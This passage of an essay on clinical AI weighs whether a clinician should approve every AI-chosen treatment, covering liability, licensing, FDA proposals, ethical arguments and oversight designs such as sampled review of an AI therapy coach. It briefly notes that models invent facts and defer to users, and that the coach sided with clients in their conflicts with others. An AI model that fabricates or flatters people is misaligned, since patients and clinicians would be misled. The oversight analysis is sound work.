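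The bus driver's doctor probably faces little legal risk in choosing another drug. Several classes of drug are standard treatments for high blood pressure, so he can reject amlodipine and still give standard care. In the chemotherapy story, by contrast, rejecting the AI's standard dose always meant giving a non-standard one. A short note about the bus route would help him explain his choice if anyone questioned it later.

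Some legislators are more worried about doctors deferring to AI. Missouri's SB 1598, one of the liability bills that hadn't passed by the summer, would extend malpractice to negligent or excessive reliance on AI. If jurors also blame doctors for rejecting good AI advice, doctors could face legal risk whether they follow the advice or not, unless they can show that they used their own judgement. That might lead them to review AI advice more carefully, or only to do more paperwork.

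Doctors could also face more pressure to defer to AI as it improves. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that once AI clearly outperformed doctors at some task, malpractice law could in effect require doctors to use it. Doctors might then lose the skills needed to check the AI.

### Licensing AI like a doctor

Bressman thinks regulators should license clinical AI much as they license clinicians. The FDA's device rules suit a tool with one narrow task, such as reading a particular kind of scan, because developers can test that task thoroughly. A language model can interpret blood tests, adjust doses and counsel patients, which makes it more like a practitioner. A licence would require the AI to meet a standard before entering practice and to be monitored afterwards, and could start with supervised practice.

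He compares Utah's approach to American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed huge differences between medical schools and helped bring about common standards. He thinks Utah is repeating the earlier disorder by letting a company help set its own benchmarks and collect much of the evidence after launch. He doesn't want AI to get a licence by passing a medical exam, since models can do well on exams and still invent facts or defer to the user. Regulators would need new tests for these faults, and a central authority to set the standard.

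The state bills use the word "licence" but lack much of this. Under Iowa's bill, a company could get provisional permission if the board missed a deadline. It is hard to imagine a surgeon being allowed to practise on that basis. Separate state licences could also recreate the uneven standards that Bressman wants to avoid. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that companies might decide smaller states were "not worth it" if they faced 50 sets of rules.

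A deeper objection is that licensing relies partly on human traits that an AI may not share. A doctor who passes a broad set of exams and years of supervised training can usually be trusted with cases the examiners never tested, while an AI may handle a rare disease well and then misread a common abbreviation. Licensing also relies on a doctor's fear of losing her career, and since an AI has no career, the penalty would have to fall on the company. An update can also change the AI for every patient overnight, so a licence would need to apply to a particular version or require new tests after each significant change.

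These are good reasons not to copy medical licensing exactly, but they don't show that the current device rules are better. The FDA is considering a combination of the two. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI that proposes judging risk by how independently a system acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA paper also proposes competence tests modelled on medical training and licensure, followed by checks with clinicians or patients and monitoring after release. Lenz observes that these steps are close to the testing device makers already do, with new names, and that the FDA paper doesn't explain how developers should set the standard a system must meet.

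The paper is not binding, and there is no agreed pass mark. On 8 December the Federation of State Medical Boards also called for physician-level standards for AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). Its recommendations will take effect only where state boards adopt them. If "physician-level" means as good as the average physician, regulators will first have to measure how often physicians make the same mistakes as the AI. Utah's officials could not do this for prescription renewals.

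## Should a clinician always have the final say?

Five arguments, based on errors, values, consent, responsibility and trust, support requiring a clinician to approve every AI-chosen treatment before it takes effect. Each gives a good reason to involve a clinician at some point, but often not at the approval step. The main argument against the requirement is that clinicians are scarce, and waiting for one can also harm patients.

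### Catching errors

The simplest argument is about safety.

1. AI systems sometimes choose harmful treatments.
2. A clinician who has to approve each choice prevents more harm than they cause.
3. Clinics should use any check that prevents more harm than it causes.
4. Therefore, a clinician should approve every AI-chosen treatment.

Whether a clinician's approval prevents more harm than it causes is a factual question, and the answer varies. In the dermatology study described earlier, doctors who could overrule the AI were wrong more often than the AI alone. A defender of approval can fairly reply that stopping one fatal dose outweighs several small mistakes, but this supports approval only where there is evidence that doctors stop fatal doses.

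In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) argue that a second opinion could also come from another AI instead of a clinician, as long as it is independent of the first. A fixed model given the same data again will repeat its mistake. They do not specify how different two systems must be to count as independent. In the Doctorina evaluation, different systems all failed on some of the same patients, but a doctor would have been little help there, since the physicians also failed on nearly all of those patients.

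### Whose values

IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups for doctors. It ranked them by how long patients survived without the disease. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objected that this builds in a value, long life, which some patients rank below comfort or time at home. Worse, doctor and patient might not notice that the list contains a value judgement at all. Her point suggests this argument:

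1. The best treatment depends partly on what the patient values.
2. Software may rank treatments by values that she doesn't share.
3. A clinician can find out what she wants and correct the choice.
4. Therefore, a clinician should approve every AI-chosen treatment.

McDougall instead thinks the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, and that it is too late for a doctor to discuss them once the software has produced its list. She proposes "value-flexible" AI, which takes the patient's goals as an input. If the bus driver entered her route and the software moved diuretics to the bottom of the list, a doctor's approval would add little on this point.

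The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall fails to separate evidence-based advice from decision-making. A ranking by survival is only advice, and doctor and patient can still choose the amber option. This reply is convincing for Watson, which only advised, but less convincing for software that fills in the prescription, because someone then has to notice the value judgement and undo it.

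Relying on the clinician's judgement here is also a problem because doctors have values of their own. The American urologists in the first section recommended more prostate operations than their patients would have wanted. A doctor's real advantage is being able to talk with patients. People with a new illness often don't know what they want until they have talked it through, and a questionnaire may only record their first guess. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines doctor and patient changing the software's inputs together to see how easily its recommendation shifts. He worries that this might only soothe patients by giving them something to play with, and that rushed clinics wouldn't have time for it. It also requires a doctor who is talking to the patient, since one who approves prescriptions from a queue knows no more about details like the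 bus route than the software does.

### Consent and explanation

1. A patient can't properly consent to a treatment unless someone can explain it and answer her questions.
2. Software can't do this adequately.
3. A clinician who approves the treatment can.
4. Therefore, a clinician should approve every AI-chosen treatment.

Ploug and Holm give the best reason to doubt software's explanations. They argue that explaining a treatment is partly a moral act, because the doctor has to judge what this patient can follow, what she needs to know and where she is vulnerable. They expected AI to outperform doctors in some fields long before it could make those judgments. Chatbots have become fluent and patient explainers since 2023, so that gap has probably narrowed, but a fluent explanation may not give the system's real reason for choosing the drug.

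The step from explanation to approval is weaker. A doctor who approves a prescription may never speak to the patient, while a nurse or pharmacist can explain a drug without having approved it. An explainer who can't change anything is of limited use, because if the bus driver mentions her route to the pharmacist, someone must be able to act on it. For that she needs a way to reach a clinician with authority, but a clinician doesn't need to have approved the drug in advance.

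Consent also raises the question of whether the patient should know that an AI was involved. Cohen describes a doctor who recommends removing a man's prostate without telling him that an AI proposed it. He concludes that US law generally wouldn't hold the doctor liable for not disclosing this, with possible exceptions, such as when the patient asks or when the AI has an outsized role. Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients, and nobody expects them to list all this. Cohen thinks that silence about the AI doesn't violate the patient's autonomy if the AI is just another such input, but is much harder to defend if the AI is more like a second surgeon who takes over once the patient is asleep.

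By that test, a doctor's quick approval could make consent worse. The less thought the doctor gives to a prescription, the more the AI resembles the substitute surgeon, and the doctor's name on it leads the patient to think the doctor chose the treatment.

Ploug and Holm argue that if an AI performs better than doctors, patients should have a right to be offered the treatment it chooses, even if no doctor can explain the choice. Instead of an explanation, patients would learn what data the AI uses, how it may be biased, how well it performs and how the work is divided between the AI and staff.

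### Someone to answer for the treatment

1. When a treatment harms a patient, someone should answer for it.
2. Software can't, since blaming it makes no sense.
3. A clinician who approves a treatment accepts responsibility for it.
4. Therefore, a clinician should approve every AI-chosen treatment.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A clinician with the final say over an AI's choice of treatment could end up in the same position.

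One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks because they didn't want to shut the reactor down.

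Similarly, a doctor who approves lisinopril from a summary that omits the patient's last kidney test could have rejected the prescription, but she saw nothing on the screen that gave her a reason to.

Defenders of approval can fairly say that this objection applies only to approval done badly. It is reasonable to hold doctors responsible if they have the full record, enough time and real freedom to say no, but meeting those conditions makes approval much more expensive. Removing the doctor doesn't solve the problem, because responsibility may then be divided among so many parties that nobody is held accountable, as critics of Utah's pilot have argued.

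A better principle is that each party should be responsible for what it controls. The company would answer for what its software does within the agreed limits, the clinic for choosing the software and staffing the review, and the doctor for what she could have seen. The patient would then have someone to hold responsible whether or not a doctor approved the prescription.

### Trust and reliance

A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but he doesn't trust her. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), uses this example to separate trust from reliance. On the philosophical accounts he discusses, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill, or holding that they ought to do what you trust them to do. An AI has no goodwill and can't have obligations, so patients can only rely on it. This gives a fifth argument:

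1. Good care depends on trust between patient and clinician.
2. Patients can rely on software but can't trust it.
3. If software makes the decisions, patients lose some of that trust.
4. Therefore, clinicians should keep the final say.

Hatherley warns of the loss but doesn't propose requiring a doctor's approval to prevent it, and part of his reasoning counts against that solution. He says that if an AI becomes more accurate than doctors, they will be obliged to defer to it. A doctor who signs whatever a better system recommends no longer has authority over the decision.

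Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that at least one philosophical account of trust allows an AI to be trustworthy. Trust can also mean relying on something without watching it closely, as people do with an insulin pump when they sleep. I think the dispute over the word matters less than Hatherley's other example, a man whose GP has supported him through a painful illness for 15 years.

A contract doctor who approves that man's prescription from a queue has no such relationship with him. The argument therefore supports keeping his GP involved in his care much more than it supports approval by whichever doctor is on shift. For people without a primary care provider, software doesn't displace a relationship, though it may weaken the pressure to find them a doctor.

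### What approval costs

A rule that requires a clinician's approval causes the most difficulty in places with few clinicians. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software in Tanzania designed to read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis where there is no trained reader. In an early Tanzanian study, the software scored 0.84 on a common measure of accuracy, which means that if you picked one person with tuberculosis and one without, it would rate the first person's X-ray as more suspicious 84% of the time. If a radiologist had to approve every reading, many people might get no reading. But the software also misses cases, and someone it wrongly clears may go home untreated and infect others.

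This concerns diagnosis rather than treatment, but the same choice arises with drugs. Brown and Yamoah want patients to know that an AI is involved, to get an explanation in their own language, and to be able to have a human review the result before anyone acts on it. They don't ask for a human to approve every case. They offer these principles as hypotheses, and haven't tested whether short-staffed clinics could supply the reviewers. In a district without a radiologist, a right to human review could mean a long wait or journey.

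There is little direct evidence that waiting for approval harms patients. The most relevant study is the small Stanford insulin trial, in which patients reached a suitable dose much sooner when a voice assistant adjusted it without waiting for a clinician. Utah officials cite an estimate of deaths from untaken medicines, but it covers every reason for not taking them and doesn't separate out patients who were waiting for a doctor.

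The time doctors spend on approvals is easier to work out. At one minute each, 1,000 approvals take almost 17 hours, enough for about 67 appointments of 15 minutes. At five minutes each, which would allow a look at the patient's record, they take 83 hours, or about 333 appointments. A clinic has to choose between quick approvals that catch few mistakes and careful ones that take doctors away from other patients. Quick approval may be the worst option, because patients still wait and nobody has properly judged the prescription.

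### Refusing AI, or asking for a human

Clinicians could instead step in only for patients who want them to. In 2020, Ploug and Holm proposed that patients should have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning and have a physician do the work. They later defended this right mainly as a political one that lets citizens act on reasonable concerns about AI's place in society. On this view, the bus driver could refuse the software because she fears it will lead to the local clinic closing, even though it is good for her.

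It seems simpler to base the right on the patient's autonomy, because then no clinic has to judge whether her fears are reasonable. Even so, the right shouldn't oblige a doctor to give her a harmful treatment, or cost so much that other patients go without care.

The right to a human decision-maker is fairly new, and van Kolfschooten (2024) notes in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* that it isn't among the traditional rights of patients. Cohen doubts that it carries over to medicine from courts and welfare offices, where the state imposes its decisions on people. Patients, by contrast, have sought care and can get a second opinion. This argument is less convincing if every clinic a patient can reach uses the same software.

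There are also AI tools that patients and clinicians usually cannot opt out of. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* gives the example of hospital software that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

By 2023, Ploug and Holm had found a weakness in their proposed right to refuse AI. Patients who refuse it also lose its benefits, and they lose more as AI improves. Ploug and Holm now put more weight on a right to a second opinion from a doctor or another AI, and think it may turn out that only an AI should give it. Holm has not abandoned the right to refuse, and Holm (2024) lists "human only" care among the things patients need.

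Letting patients request a clinician's review protects their preferences better than their safety. A patient on lisinopril who hasn't opened a letter about her kidneys won't know to ask for a doctor. People who do ask are probably more confident and have more time than average, and if the review costs extra, they will also be richer.

### Three treatments

A clinician can check a treatment before it starts or soon afterwards. Checking first prevents the harm that an error would do in the meantime, but makes everyone wait:

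benefit of checking first = e × c × h − w

Here e is the share of the AI's choices that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the clinician catches, h is the harm that a caught error would have done before the later check, and w is the harm that waiting does to the average patient. (The formula assumes that the clinician is equally good at both times.)

Suppose 2% of renewals like the bus driver's amlodipine are wrong, the doctor catches half of those, and a check done after the renewal would come a week later. For every 1,000 patients, checking first spares ten people a week on the wrong drug, or 70 days in total. If approval takes two days and 5% of patients have already run out of tablets, 50 people miss two days each, or 100 days. Neither figure is alarming for a stable blood pressure drug. A clinic could also remove most of the harm from waiting by prompting patients a week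 early or letting pharmacists supply a few tablets in the meantime. The doctor's time is therefore a stronger objection to approval here than the delay.

The bus driver's own doctor could save that time by approving a rule once a year. The software would renew her amlodipine every 90 days unless her blood pressure left a set range, her ankles swelled or another doctor changed her drugs. Her doctor, who knows her, would make one decision a year in place of four quick ones by strangers, but the rule would still depend on any ankle swelling being reported to the software.

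Overnight insulin dosing is different because it can't wait for a doctor's approval in the morning. With a sensor reading every five minutes, the algorithm makes 96 decisions in eight hours. An error in any one of these small doses does little harm, since the algorithm can correct it after the next reading. A clinician does approve the settings, but supporters of mandatory approval who cite this concede that approving a rule can be enough. Automation works here because the sensor reports back within minutes and an alarm can wake the patient. Most drugs have no such safeguards, so opponents of mandatory approval shouldn't generalise from insulin.

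Suppose a retired teacher of 74 has advanced lung cancer. Software estimates that chemotherapy would give her ten more weeks on average, several of them spent in hospital or feeling very ill. Her granddaughter is getting married next month. If she has chemotherapy and regrets it, she can't get those weeks back, and if she chooses comfort care, she may lose time she would have wanted. A few days of discussion usually do little harm by comparison. The software can't find the correct answer in her records, so a clinician should talk to her before anything starts.

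Even so, the patient has the final say. She can refuse chemotherapy against the doctor's advice, and the doctor can decline to give a treatment that would only hurt her. Opponents of universal approval can accept all this, and add that a clinic could use the 17 hours it spends approving renewals to talk with patients about such decisions. If an oncologist visits her town only once a month, software could help her prepare questions, and a nurse could treat her pain between visits.

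### Oversight to match the stakes

Approval is only one way for clinicians to oversee an AI.

| Arrangement | What it can prevent | What it tends to miss | Where it fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every case | Errors visible on the clinician's screen | Rare errors, and facts missing from the screen | Serious decisions that are hard to reverse |
| Live monitoring | Harm that develops slowly enough for someone to step in | Sudden harm, or several emergencies at once | Dose changes in hospital |
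| Escalation by the software | Cases with known warning signs | Dangers that the software has no data on | Routine treatment with clear limits |
| Review of a sample afterwards | Faults that recur across many patients | Harm to the patients in whom the fault first appears | Frequent decisions that are easy to reverse |
| Review at the patient's request | Treatment that the patient doesn't want | Errors that she can't notice | Any treatment, alongside another check |

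A large mental health service has combined several of these approaches. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports on 352,649 conversations over about ten months between therapy patients and an AI coach from the company Grow Therapy. The coach helps people practise skills between sessions. It is not allowed to diagnose, recommend drugs or change a treatment plan, so the study is evidence about oversight, not about AI-chosen treatment.

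A separate model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If the risk seems serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows the patient a crisis line number and alerts their therapist, who decides whether the coach may resume. Another model later scores every conversation. Clinicians review a selection weighted towards conversations with safety events, low scores or unusual length, plus a random sample of the rest.

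Scult and colleagues reject reviewing every output because people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Their own reviewers found two faults that would have been hard to see in a single case. The safety model was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the coach was favoring clients in their conflicts with others, partly because it retained so much of what they had said. The company adjusted the safety model's alarm threshold and shortened the coach's memory.

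Conversations that the scoring model flagged turned out to be poor about four times as often as the others. That sounds reassuring, but it doesn't show that the flags find most of the poor conversations. If the model flags a share q of all conversations, the share of all the poor conversations that it catches is

4q / (1 + 3q)

If 5% of conversations were flagged, reviewers who read only those would see 17% of the poor ones. If 20% were flagged, they would see half. The random sample is therefore essential, because it is the only way to estimate what the flags miss. Scult and colleagues don't report what share of conversations was flagged or how many crises the safety model missed, and they don't compare their method with review of every conversation. All five authors work for Grow Therapy, advise it or collaborate with it on research.

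### What would change each side's mind

People who want clinician approval for safety reasons should be willing to drop it for a class of drug once a fair comparison shows that serious harm is no more common without it. They would need about 30,000 renewals without a single case of serious harm to be reasonably confident, by the rule of three, that the rate is below one in 10,000. They could also reasonably insist that the software has access to laboratory results, that patients can reach a clinician quickly at no extra charge, and that the company pays compensation for mistakes. An update to the software would be a reason to restore approval until the new version had passed the same tests.

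Opponents of universal approval should still accept an approval requirement where tests with planted errors show that clinicians catch most dangerous mistakes, and where patients can wait safely. They should also accept one for choices like the retired teacher's, at least until software can help people work out what they want as well as a good doctor does. If clinicians turned out to have time to spare, most of the case against approval would no longer hold.

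People who value the relationship between patient and doctor for its own sake won't decide this question on error rates alone. They might still accept routine prescriptions without a clinician's approval if the time saved went into longer appointments. Clinics could just as easily use that time to see more patients, or employ fewer doctors, so anyone who proposes this change should write the longer appointments into the software contract.
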